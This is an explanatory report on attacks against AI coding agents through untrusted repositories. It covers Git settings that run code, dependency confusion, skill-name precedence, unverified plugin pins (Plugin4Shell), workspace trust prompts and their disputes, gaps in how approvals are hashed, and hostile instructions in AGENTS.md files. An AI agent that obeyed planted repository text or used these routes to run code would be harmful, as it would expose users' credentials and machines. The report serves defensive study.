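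OpenAI's record lists the fixed versions of Codex, although Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, lists Codex as still exploitable. OpenAI published three CVEs on the day of Manifold's report, each for a different Git setting. The settings were core.fsmonitor, one that specifies the location of Git's hooks, and one involving a filter that Git applies to files. Three unrelated research groups had reported the flaws. Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs reported the filter flaw, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) dates that report to 2 June.

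Vendors told Manifold that five of its eight reports covered flaws they already knew about, so several people had clearly found these flaws independently. Attackers could have found them too, but there is no sign that they used them. As of 1 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) reported no known exploitation of the hooks flaw in Codex. This is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, since an attack that runs in the background when someone opens a folder would be easy to miss.

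### Stopping the call or blanking the setting

A program can wait to run Git until the user trusts the folder, as Visual Studio Code does, or it can disable the dangerous settings each time it calls Git, as the fish shell does.

Waiting until the user accepts the prompt covers every setting, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the program holds back all its Git calls. Claude Code 2.0.34 held back only one call, so Nizry could succeed with another. Once the user accepts, the repository's configuration applies in full, and someone who trusts a client's project enough to work on it will probably accept.

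Neutralising the settings also protects the user after that point, but only against settings the developers know about. paddo adds that every new feature that calls Git has to repeat the protection, and that a Claude Code feature added after Sonar's fixes didn't fully repeat it.

grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports a small test from 9 September 2026 that shows how easily people can choose the wrong setting. grith prepared a folder that arrived with its own .git folder and a harmless command in core.fsmonitor, and then ran git status in three ways. With Git's defaults, the command ran. It also ran with safe.bareRepository set to "explicit", the defence that Steven's advisory strongly recommends. It didn't run when grith blanked core.fsmonitor for that one call. In a separate test with a bare repository hidden inside another, safe.bareRepository worked as intended.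 Each setting covers a different delivery route, which agrees with Git's documentation.

An agent has to blank core.fsmonitor on the command line, because the repository's value overrides the one in the user's own configuration. Manifold recommends the command-line method to agent developers. OpenCVE's page includes AI-generated advice to blank the setting in the user's configuration, which wouldn't work. Users who receive a repository as files can inspect its configuration before they start an agent, or make a clean clone.

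grith then searched the installed programs for these settings. Claude Code 2.1.263 and two later versions contained text that blanks core.fsmonitor, turns off Git's hooks and sets safe.bareRepository to "explicit". Codex 0.153.4 contained neither core.fsmonitor nor safe.bareRepository, and grith concludes that OpenAI closed the path in another way. grith also writes that Claude Code applies its protection to every Git call, but finding the text in a program doesn't prove that every call uses it. paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 directly and found that core.fsmonitor no longer ran in an untrusted folder, at least when Claude Code answers a single request and exits. Neither check settles the status of the second Claude Code finding, which according to paddo involves a different setting.

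grith sells a competing defence, a program that supervises everything an agent starts at the level of the operating system. Its table of the GitSpawn findings credits its own product with catching every one it lists, although it reproduced the attack under only one agent, as it acknowledges. The three-way test doesn't depend on the product, and anyone with Git can check it.

An agent should probably both wait for approval before it calls Git and then neutralise the settings on its background calls. This sacrifices little, since core.fsmonitor only makes Git faster. King's proposed mode would be better still, because Git's developers would maintain the list of settings to ignore and each agent would only have to turn the mode on.

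### The rules an agent inherits

Anthropic can decide which project settings Claude Code accepts, but once Claude Code starts Git, Git's order of precedence also applies. An organisation that locks down Claude Code through managed settings may still be exposed, because Git lets a repository's configuration override the administrator's. Yarn created a similar exposure when it loaded a project's plugins. A repository that sets PATH can even control which program the command `git` runs.

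For background calls, an agent's developers can deal with this by listing every program the agent starts on its own behalf and finding out what each one reads from the project. The list should be short, and they control it.

They can't do the same for the commands a model chooses to run, which may include any build tool or test runner the project uses. In 2022, Stolee considered the similar case of a user who clones a repository and immediately builds it. He placed this outside Git's responsibility because the user has "ample opportunity to check" the code before running it. A coding agent may start the build seconds after the user's request, before anyone has looked at the files. The agent's sandbox and approval rules then have to provide the protection that Stolee expected from a careful user.

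## Package names, skill names and pinned versions

A build often starts with a package manager, a program that downloads the outside code a project needs. The project usually lists this code by name, and the package manager selects the source. Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry and get the rest from a public one, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. If both registries have a package with the same name, some common rules make the package manager install the public one, which a stranger may have uploaded.

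### Dependency confusion

Suppose a company has an internal package called acme-billing, and the latest version in its private registry is 1.4. Nobody owns that name on the public registry, so a stranger registers it there and publishes version 99.0. If the project accepts any newer version, the next update goes like this:

1. The package manager asks both registries for acme-billing.
2. The private registry offers 1.4 and the public one offers 99.0.
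3. The package manager takes the highest version from any source, so it downloads the stranger's package.
4. If the package manager runs installation scripts, the stranger's code runs immediately with the developer's permissions.

Willison (2021) pointed out in *10th February 2021* that pip, Python's standard package installer, installs the highest version of a package it finds when a user adds a second registry. This rule makes sense when the same people publish every version, because newer versions usually fix bugs. But with two registries, an attacker can get their own package installed by publishing it with the same name and a higher version number, which is called dependency confusion. PostgreSQL had a similar weakness when it called the best-matching function regardless of who wrote it.

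The security researcher Alex Birsan made the attack widely known in February 2021. Birsan published packages with the same names as companies' internal packages, and the companies' build systems downloaded and ran them. According to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, from the open-source foundation CNCF, Birsan reported the problem to at least 35 companies and earned at least $130,000 in bounties. Microsoft paid $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each. CNCF mainly blames the way companies had configured their package managers, so each company had to repair its own repositories and builds.

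### PyTorch, December 2022

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had the same problem 22 months later. Its developers publish a nightly build, an experimental version with the newest changes, in their own registry. The build depended on a package there called torchtriton. Someone registered that name on PyPI, and PyTorch (2022) reports that people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI package instead.

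The substitute collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, and SSH keys, which let a user log in to other computers. It also took up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent everything out through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that normally turn a domain name into an address. It did this only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen. The stable release of PyTorch wasn't affected.

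Wiz (2022), a security company, reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. But copying people's SSH keys goes far beyond what a demonstration requires, and victims had no way to confirm the deletion.

PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI. Registering a placeholder is an easy and effective defence for one name, but a company has to repeat it for every internal name on every public registry it uses.

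PyTorch attributes the incident to PyPI taking precedence over other registries. Willison and the security company OX Security instead say that pip chooses the highest version. Moving the private registry to the top of the list doesn't fix the problem if the package manager ignores the order and picks the highest version.

### What each remedy guarantees

An npm scope is a prefix to a package's name, such as @acme. SLSA (2024), a project that publishes guidance on software supply chains, explains that a company can claim its scope on the public registry so that attackers can't register its internal package names. A configuration file sets which registry npm uses for each scope. If a machine lacks this file, npm looks in the public registry, but a company that has claimed its scope there should get an error instead of someone else's package.

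Scopes don't protect old packages without a prefix, and they don't stop someone from registering a prefix that looks official. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) cites @ibm-ptc/greet-me, which targeted IBM, and @swiggy-private/analytics, which targeted the food delivery company Swiggy. A scope shows that one account controls a set of packages, but not that the account belongs to the company its name suggests.

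NuGet, Microsoft's package manager for .NET, lets developers write patterns that link package names or prefixes to registries, a feature called package source mapping. NuGet then looks for a matching package only in the registry given. If acme-billing is mapped to the private registry, its version number on the public registry has no effect. Once mapping is on, a package that matches no pattern fails to install instead of coming from a registry the developer didn't choose.

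Both methods depend on configuration. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that they guide the package manager's choice but add nothing to the package to prove which registry it came from. One overlooked build server can therefore expose a company even if every developer's laptop is configured correctly.

Under PEP 708, a 2023 proposal for Python, an installer that finds the same name in several registries should stop with an error unless the registries' own records confirm that the copies belong to the same project. In the acme-billing example, the developer would see an error and could investigate. The proposal protects people only if their installer implements it, and companies that deliberately publish a package in two places also need registries that support the extra records.

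uv, a newer Python package manager, avoids the conflict by default. It goes through the registries in order, stops at the first one that has the name and considers only the versions there. If the private registry comes first, uv installs version 1.4. A user who prefers pip's rule has to select an option with "unsafe" in its name.

uv's rule has the same limits as a Unix search path. The order has to be right, and a name that the private registry lacks, perhaps because of a typing error, still goes to the public one. Developers do get the order wrong. CocoaPods, a package manager for iPhone apps, also uses the order of its registries, and Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, found that an example in its official documentation put the public registry first.

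A lockfile records the exact versions a package manager chose and can also serve to verify the packages, according to *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, a study of seven package managers (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025). If the lockfile includes a hash of each package's contents, later installations either get the same bytes or fail. This protects a project whose first installation fetched genuine packages, until someone updates the dependencies and the package manager chooses versions again. A lockfile would therefore have done little to protect people who wanted the newest PyTorch every day.

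The most thorough remedy is to make developers name the source of each private package. Schmidt and colleagues compared eight package managers and found that npm, pip and CocoaPods were open to dependency confusion, while Cargo, Go modules, Maven, Carthage and SwiftPM were not, because they require an explicit source. But with Carthage and SwiftPM, developers have to trust whoever controls the source's address. If a GitHub user changes their account name, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one only until someone else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original.

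### Available defences and used defences

Many companies remained exposed after 2021, though the published figures should be read carefully. RedHunt Labs' *Top Organizations on GitHub Vulnerable to Dependency Confusion Attacks*, a scan from soon after Birsan's report, found at least one related misconfiguration in 212 of the 1,000 most popular organisations on GitHub. That count includes links to dead websites and deleted GitHub accounts, which are a different problem. Only 93 repositories, about 0.5% of the 20,220 with a dependency file, used a package name an attacker could claim.

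Orca Security reports a much higher figure. In the cloud systems it scans, 49% of organisations had at least one asset that depended on a package name missing from the public registry. An organisation that depends on such a name can still be safe, for example if it always gets the package from its private registry. Both companies sell products that find these problems.

Schmidt and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the attack. They first examined 9,212 iPhone apps downloaded in 2024 and found that 2,084 of them (22.6%) contained library names that nobody had registered with CocoaPods. This is an upper bound on the share of vulnerable apps among those whose libraries they could identify, since they couldn't see the order in which each company's build system searched the registries.

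In 2025, researchers looked at apps from 105 companies that invite security reports and found that 34 of the companies used unregistered package names. The researchers published test packages under some of these names. The packages sent back only enough information to identify the installation, such as the machine's name and network address. Systems at nine companies installed one of the packages. Nine is a minimum, because a company appeared in the results only if it happened to update its dependencies during the test.

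Microsoft was among the nine, even though it had paid Birsan four years earlier and had published advice on avoiding the attack. A large company has many projects, and someone has to apply the advice to each one.

Developers use hashes even less. Schmidt and colleagues found 5,137 CocoaPods libraries that pointed to abandoned GitHub addresses. A CocoaPods library's publisher can specify a commit hash, which prevents someone who takes over the address from replacing the code. Only 33 of these libraries (0.64%) had a hash for every version. Hashes may be more common in maintained libraries, but Apple discourages developers from pinning SwiftPM packages to a commit.

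None of these studies measured how many companies use npm scopes or NuGet's mapping, so they can't show which remedy prevented the most attacks. They do show that not everyone was protected, even though good remedies existed.

CocoaPods and npm have since reduced the damage without waiting for each company to act. In May 2025, partly because of this research, CocoaPods' developers decided to reject new libraries that run commands during installation. npm version 12, released in July 2026, doesn't run installation scripts by default. A package manager may still choose the wrong package, but the attacker's code is unlikely to run unnoticed unless the package also works like the real one.

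### Two skills with the same name

A user can run a skill in Claude Code by typing a slash and the skill's name. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists what happens when names conflict.

| Where the name appears | What runs when the user types it |
|---|---|
| Managed skills and the user's or project's | The managed skill |
| The user's skills and the project's | The user's skill |
| The project's skills and those that come with Claude Code | The project's skill |
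| The project's skills and a built-in command | The project's skill, in a local terminal session |
| A plugin's skills and any of the user's or project's | The user's or project's skill, while the plugin's runs under a name with the plugin's name in front |

Claude Code therefore ranks personal skills above project skills, the reverse of its order for settings. In the earlier example, the maintainers' choice of model overrode Ana's, but if she and the maintainers each had a skill called deploy, hers would run. *Navigating Claude Code* calls this a precedence inversion that surprises people, and recommends giving a project's skills distinct names.

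The order for skills seems safer. Someone who types the name of their own skill expects to run it, and a repository they just cloned shouldn't be able to substitute another. However, a general skill that a developer wrote years ago can override a team's deployment steps for one project. That could cause a failed deployment, but the agent would still be following instructions the developer wrote.

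The protection doesn't extend to Anthropic's own skills and commands. If a repository contains a skill called code-review, it replaces the one that comes with Claude Code, much as a program named ls in the current folder can run in place of the system's ls. The alias /review still runs Anthropic's version. A prefix would let a team adapt the review to its project without taking over the name.

Ordinary cloud sessions load a repository's skills but not those in the user's home folder. The same command can therefore run Ana's deploy skill on her laptop and the maintainers' deploy skill in the cloud, unless she renames one of them.

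A skill's name can also affect when it runs. Since version 2.1.286, if a managed, personal or project skill called verify or simplify is available when a session starts, Claude Code instructs the model to run it before most commits. This doesn't apply to plugin skills with the same names.

### Prefixes for plugins and tools

Other products use prefixes too. According to awesome-copilot's *Security & Code Quality Plugin* (2026), Copilot's command-line program identifies a plugin by its name and its marketplace, the catalogue it came from, and prefixes the plugin's commands with the plugin's name. lzw.me documents an add-on for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in which a project's skill overrides the user's, but the user can still reach their own by adding a prefix.

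MCP tools need a similar rule because two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. Claude Code puts the server's name before the tool's name. In 2025, Google's documentation for Gemini CLI described a different rule, in which the first server to register a tool name could use it unchanged and later servers' tools got a prefix. Which tool the plain name referred to therefore depended on the order in which the servers registered.

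A prefix distinguishes two things with the same name, but it doesn't necessarily identify their owner. The npm registry allows only the owner of a scope to publish under it. But a plugin's author can choose almost any name, and whoever adds an MCP server to a settings file chooses its name. Anthropic reserves one prefix, anthropic-skills, for skills that Claude Code downloads from the user's claude.ai account. If a plugin takes that name and one of its skills conflicts with a downloaded skill, the downloaded skill runs.

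Naming rules also matter less when the user doesn't type a name, because the model then chooses a skill by its description. If two skills have similar descriptions, the model may pick either one, even if their prefixes differ.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. Its marketplace entry gives the location of its files, often a Git repository. The entry may also pin the plugin to one commit, which is a recorded state of those files. Git identifies a commit by a 40-character hash that it computes from the contents, so a changed file produces a different hash. A company can review one commit, pin it and expect every employee to receive the code it reviewed.

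On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the pin still looked intact. That code had all the user's permissions, and AIR says the attack required no action from a user who already had the plugin.

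| Agent | Status | What the vendor has published or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a new check of plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No known fix in late September | Nothing about the flaw |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR that it is retiring the program |

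Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' release notes. It found no CVE number for the flaw, and the silent fix in Claude Code follows the pattern of several earlier ones.

To fix this, the agent has to check which commit of the plugin it downloaded and stop if that differs from the pinned one. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this check as one line of code. All four vendors had omitted it, perhaps because a request for one exact commit doesn't seem to need checking.

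AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a plugin filter and says the flaw affected neither, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. OpenAI's changelog entry and Anthropic's confirmation support the technical finding. AIR's claim that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable is harder to accept, because an attacker must also control the repository behind a plugin the victim uses.

That condition is plausible, since the author may turn malicious, someone may steal the maintainer's account, or the repository may change hands. AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills that were open to hijacking through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Schmidt and colleagues' work on abandoned GitHub addresses makes this kind of hijacking credible, although it concerned packages rather than skills.

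A marketplace can't fully fix the flaw because the agent downloads the files, so the agent has to check them. Users of Claude Code and Codex need the fixed versions or later. For all four agents, Digital Matters advises companies to restrict who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins point to.

### What a pin can't promise

A working pin guarantees only that the content is the same as before. If a reviewer misses malicious code in a plugin, every machine that uses the pin will install that code. If the company in the first example creates its lockfile after the stranger publishes acme-billing 99.0, the package manager will keep installing 99.0 and verifying that it hasn't been altered.

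Coding agents may choose the wrong package initially more often. SLSA lists names that language models have invented among the package names an attacker might register. If an attacker has already registered a name that an agent invents, a scope or source mapping can't help because there is no genuine package to protect. Someone has to check that the package is genuine before the agent installs it.

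The pin also has to cover the code that runs. CocoaPods' lockfile contains a checksum, but CocoaPods computes it from the library's specification, a file that contains the code's download address. An attacker who takes over that address can change the library without changing the checksum, a gap much like the one in direnv's approvals.

Pinning delays security fixes, because a pinned plugin doesn't receive them until someone reviews a newer version and moves the pin. The extra work is probably worthwhile for a plugin that can run commands on every developer's machine.

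Remote MCP servers are the hardest to pin. Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin can pin a server's address but not its responses, which the operator can change without a commit or a review. A company can sometimes avoid this by running its own copy of the server at a fixed version. Otherwise it has to trust the operator for as long as the plugin stays installed.

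## Prompts that ask whether to trust a folder

A company can review a plugin before pinning it, but nobody has reviewed a repository that a developer just cloned, so code editors and coding agents ask the developer whether to trust it. They usually ask once, when the developer opens the folder, and answering yes covers nearly everything inside. Microsoft introduced the best-known such prompt, Workspace Trust, in its editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) in 2021.

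### One decision instead of many

Before Workspace Trust, VS Code and its extensions asked about each danger separately. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, describes how the Jupyter extension warned users that notebooks could run JavaScript. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, needed its own dialog because it ran as soon as a project loaded. Dias, a member of the VS Code team, compares this to whack-a-mole. The developers added a prompt for each vulnerability discovered, and users had to answer several slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project.

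Workspace Trust combined these into one decision. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code opens it in Restricted Mode, which lets people read and edit the files but limits anything that might run the project's code. The current VS Code documentation, *Workspace Trust*, describes these restrictions and the reasons for them.

| What VS Code restricts | Why |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A project can define commands, such as a build, and one of them may be malicious |
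| Debugging | Starting a debugger can run other programs |
| The terminal | Some shells run code from the current folder when they start |
| Some project settings | They contain the location of a program to run |
| Extensions whose authors haven't declared them safe for this mode | They run code and may obey the project's settings |
| AI agents | Any file an agent reads could contain a prompt injection, text that makes the model follow someone other than its user |

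When the user trusts the folder, VS Code lifts all these restrictions at once and remembers the answer. The user can also trust a parent folder, which covers every project in it, including ones they clone later. Dias explains that most developers keep their code in one main folder, so trusting that folder saves them many prompts.

VS Code can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from. The prompt asks about the project's authors because the user often knows whether the code came from their employer, a friend or a stranger. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Workspace Trust* (2021), Microsoft's roadmap aimed to make it safe to clone a repository and read its source code. Workspace Trust wasn't meant to make a stranger's code safe to run.

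### How users responded

Microsoft first tried a less intrusive design. VS Code opened new folders in Restricted Mode, marked this with icons, and showed a notification asking about trust only when a feature needed it. In tests, people overlooked the icons and ignored the notification, and very few used it to grant trust. Some thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. Dias partly blames "Notification Fatigue", because VS Code already showed so many notifications.

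Microsoft therefore released a dialog that users had to answer before they could continue. They could no longer overlook the question, but they could still answer it without thinking. People tend to stop reading warnings they see often, and this one appeared for every new folder. Dias's evidence shows that people miss unobtrusive warnings. He doesn't report how often users accepted the dialog or whether they made good decisions, so his evidence doesn't show that they read it.

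Dias turned the dialog off on his own computer. He trusted one folder for Microsoft's code and kept everything else in another, where projects opened in Restricted Mode. In mid-2026, VS Code made it the default to open new folders in Restricted Mode without showing the dialog, so users can browse a folder first and trust it when they are ready (GitHub, 2026).

The new default resembles the design that failed in testing, although a banner across the top now shows that the folder is restricted. People can look at the files before they decide, which is an improvement. But they may make that decision when a feature they want isn't working and trusting the folder is the quickest way to get it back.

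### Fake job interviews

In 2021, Dias wrote that there had not yet been an exploit through VS Code. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes a campaign, active since at least December 2022, in which attackers have since used the trust prompt as one of their steps:

1. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency or AI companies and take a developer through a realistic hiring process.
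2. They ask the developer to complete an exercise in a repository on a well-known hosting site.
3. The developer opens the repository in VS Code and agrees to trust its authors.
4. VS Code automatically runs a task from the project, which installs a backdoor, a program that lets the attackers control the computer.

The attackers then look for passwords, cloud credentials, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In other cases the victims ran a malicious package themselves, so an editor's trust prompt would not have helped.

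The prompt relies on what the user knows about the author, and here the attackers had spent days or weeks misleading the victim about who they were. A candidate who wants the job also has a strong reason to accept. Better wording might make some people stop, but a careful person who believed the recruiter could read the whole prompt and still accept.

Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes a similar campaign that also spreads through its victims' repositories. VPNCentral's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories* reports that by late March 2026 Trend Micro had found more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious VS Code task files. These figures don't show how many people accepted a prompt. Some of the infected repositories had ties to established organisations such as DataStax, which weakens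 VS Code's advice that repositories from well-known organisations are usually safe to trust.

Microsoft also limited what can happen after a user agrees to trust a folder. Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) announces that tasks no longer run automatically when a folder opens unless the user turns this on. This blocks the fourth step even when the attackers have deceived the user. Microsoft's other main advice is to do interview exercises in a disposable virtual machine with no access to company credentials.

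### What coding agents ask

A developer who refuses to trust a folder in VS Code can still use the text editor. Refusing is more disruptive with a coding agent, because the developer opened the folder to let the agent work in it. VS Code turns agents off in Restricted Mode.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) compares the trust prompts of four command-line agents as they stood in May. All four had the accepting answer already selected, so pressing Enter was enough to accept and start the project's MCP servers.

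| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |

Anthropic wrote in November that Claude Code shows the trust prompt in interactive sessions, and that some sessions skip a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. Claude Code normally saves the user's decision to trust a folder, but in the home folder it shows the trust prompt at each launch, presumably because that folder contains so many others.

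The trust prompt also now accounts for more of the decisions users make. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode by default, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so users answer fewer questions later in the session. Users can't rely on the second model to catch a hook or MCP server that Claude Code starts by itself, because the agent's model didn't initiate that action.

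Codex separates the decision to trust a project from the decision to trust its hooks. If the user doesn't trust the project, Codex can still work there with the user's own hooks, but it ignores the project's hooks. This is closer to Restricted Mode than having to stop when the user refuses. According to Zed's *Worktree Trust*, the Zed editor similarly starts every project in a restricted mode, where it runs MCP servers the user installed globally but doesn't start the project's own.

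The Cursor editor is based on VS Code and includes Workspace Trust. In September 2025, the security company Oasis Security reported that Cursor shipped with this feature turned off, so a project's task could run when the user opened the folder, without a trust prompt. Users who rely on Workspace Trust in Cursor may need to turn it on themselves.

Agents also run unattended, for example when a company's build system asks one to review each pull request. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, and vendors have made different choices about what happens instead:

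- Claude Code doesn't check trust when it runs non-interactively, as Anthropic noted in August 2026.
- Codex skips hooks that nobody has approved, unless whoever starts it adds an option to bypass the review. OpenAI's *Hooks* reserves this option for automation that has already checked the hooks in another way.
- Copilot CLI loads a repository's MCP servers only in trusted folders and has a separate switch for single requests that run without a conversation, according to a documentation change that loganrosen (2026) proposed.

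Codex's choice seems safer for hooks. If a team forgets to approve one, its automation may fail and someone will probably notice, whereas a malicious pull request can succeed unnoticed when an agent runs everything by default.

### The TrustFall dispute

Adversa AI published TrustFall on 7 May 2026 after testing Claude Code 2.1.129. Following Check Point's 2025 report, Anthropic had made a project's MCP servers wait until the user answered the trust prompt. Adversa found that a repository could still approve its own servers in its settings file, and that Claude Code accepted this approval once the user trusted the folder. The servers then started with all the user's permissions, outside any sandbox, before the model had done anything.

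The researchers objected to the information the prompt gave the user. They didn't claim that code ran before the prompt appeared. An older version had included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. The version they tested showed the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here".

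Adversa argues that this isn't informed consent. A user could reasonably read "here" as limiting access to the folder, but an MCP server can read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects. A user might also want the agent to edit a stranger's code without starting the stranger's programs, and the new prompt removed that choice. Anthropic's earlier prompt and Gemini CLI's list of servers show that vendors can provide more information.

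The researchers also found Anthropic's warnings inconsistent. If a project tried to turn on the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" already selected. It showed no second warning if a project approved its own MCP servers, even though a server can do harm as soon as it starts, whereas the bypass mode matters only once the model tries to use a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the extra warning was defence in depth, meaning an additional layer behind the main protection.

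Anthropic declined the report. It considers the trust prompt the security boundary for a project's entire configuration, so a user who accepts has consented to all of it. Under this view, code execution is a vulnerability only if it happens before the user accepts.

There is a good case for this position. A boundary with one clear rule is easier to test, and Anthropic fixed several flaws in which code ran too early. A prompt that listed MCP servers would still omit other ways to run code, such as the project-controlled PATH that Datadog found, and a user who saw an empty list might wrongly conclude that nothing would run. Even a complete list may not help much, because the attacker chooses the server's name. Adversa itself expects an attacker to pick something ordinary, such as the name of a code formatter. VS Code's developers had already tried separate warnings and abandoned them. A developer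 who asks an agent to fix a project will usually want it to run the project's tests, which are also code from the project's author.

These arguments support having one boundary, but they don't justify a vague question. Anthropic could avoid an incomplete list by stating the worst case, that files in this folder can start programs that can access everything the user can. It could also restore the option to continue without the project's servers and extend it to hooks. In 2025 Anthropic rewrote the prompt to fix the hooks problem Check Point had reported, so it is hard to argue now that users' understanding of the prompt doesn't matter.

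Anthropic's position is weakest for unattended runs. Adversa tested the official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in response to events such as pull requests. The action enables a project's MCP servers without a prompt. In a test repository, a server defined in the branch sent out the environment variables of the machine running the job, including a fake secret the researchers had planted. A team sets up the action before anyone has written the pull requests it will process, which weakens the argument that setting it up counts as consent.

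By November, Anthropic had documented that a repository's approval of its own servers has no effect in an untrusted folder. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because TrustFall concerns what happens after the user trusts the folder. Adversa recommends turning off these approvals in a managed settings file, which works even on a personal computer because managed settings override the repository's. For build systems, Adversa advises running Claude Code only on code that someone has reviewed, and without access to production secrets.

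### What an approval attaches to

Even a well-informed decision to trust a folder can become outdated. When the user says yes, the program has to record what they approved, and an attacker can then try to change whatever the record doesn't cover.

| Approval | What it attaches to | What can change without a new question |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code's Workspace Trust | The location of the folder or a parent folder | Anything in the folder |
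| Claude Code's trust prompt | The location of the folder | The project's settings, including hooks |
| MCP servers in Cursor before version 1.3 | The server's name | The command that starts the server |
| Codex's hook review | A hash of the hook's definition | The scripts that the hook calls |

Tying approval to a location lets the user keep working as colleagues change the project, but the program then has to identify the location correctly. Claude Code failed to do this in CVE-2026-40068, the flaw that let a repository pass as a trusted folder. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as fixed in version 2.1.84. VS Code's documentation suggests keeping unfamiliar projects in a separate folder so that they don't inherit trust from a parent folder.

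Confirming that a folder's location is correct doesn't establish whether its contents are the ones the user approved. Antunovic writes in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that researchers reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting a folder after its files change, and that all three vendors closed the reports without a fix. By Antunovic's summary, the vendors argued that trust in a folder includes later changes to its files, and that asking in every session would make the tools unusable.

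Antunovic, whose company sells a tool that checks these files, suggests as a compromise that an agent could hash the sensitive files when the user approves the folder and ask again only when one of them changes. Antunovic says that none of the three vendors does this, but Codex already does it for hooks.

Approval by name is unreliable when the project's author controls what each name refers to. In August 2025, Check Point disclosed a Cursor flaw of this kind, called MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor remembered an approved MCP server's name but not its command, so someone who could change the repository could get approval for a harmless server and later replace its command. Cursor then ran the new command each time the user opened the project. Version 1.3 made Cursor ask for approval again whenever a server's entry changed.

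Cursor still decides by name which tools the model may call without asking. *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, a July 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, explains that users can approve one tool or a whole server. The editor's prompt let users run a call once, allow it in every project or skip it, but not allow it only in the current project.

### What a hash leaves out

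Since version 0.129.0, Codex has hashed each hook's definition and skipped any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. The same rule covers hooks that come with plugins, so installing a plugin doesn't approve its hooks. An administrator's hooks don't need this review. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup, according to Datadog Security Labs.

This would have stopped the equivalent of MCPoison for hooks. But Datadog points out that Codex doesn't check the contents of the script a definition names or of any other file it refers to, which is the same gap direnv has.

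Codex could hash the script too, but the script may load a library or start another program, and that program may read a settings file. To cover everything, Codex would have to hash the whole project and ask the user again after nearly every commit. Hashing only the files that a hook names directly would be a reasonable compromise, because it would catch the simplest substitution and these files probably change less often than the rest of the code.

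The review also covers only hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* describes a test of Codex 0.143.0, released well after Codex added its hook review. The test project defined a local MCP server, and Codex started the server as soon as the user trusted the folder, before the first request and without another approval prompt. An MCP server's definition can name a program just as a hook's can, so there is little reason to review only hooks.

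Some teams use a hook to stop the agent from running destructive commands. If someone edits that hook, Codex warns the user at startup but skips the hook until the user approves the new version, so the agent runs without that protection. An administrator can avoid this by defining the hook in managed configuration and keeping its script outside the repository, so that project contributors can't change either. Codex doesn't distribute those scripts, so the organisation has to install and update them on each machine.

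## Hostile text in AGENTS.md and rule files

Codex asks users to review each new hook, but neither Codex nor Claude Code asks for a similar review of an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a folder the user already trusts. Hostile text in one of these files works only if the model follows it, but it is much harder to recognise than a hostile setting.

### Why hostile prose is hard to recognise

Anthropic can make Claude Code reject certain settings keys from a repository, but an instruction file is free text. Its author can ask for anything the agent's tools can do, in any wording or language, so developers can't check each file against a complete list of forbidden requests.

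The same instruction can be good advice in one project and an attack in another. An AGENTS.md might tell the agent to install a particular old version of a package before it runs the tests. Many projects need this because their tests break with newer versions. But the instruction is an attack if the old version has a known security flaw that the author wants to exploit. To tell the difference, a reader has to know who wrote the instruction, why they wrote it, and whether that version has a security flaw, and the file may contain none of this.

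*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents and classified it by its victim instead of its wording. A maintainer who tells the project's own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

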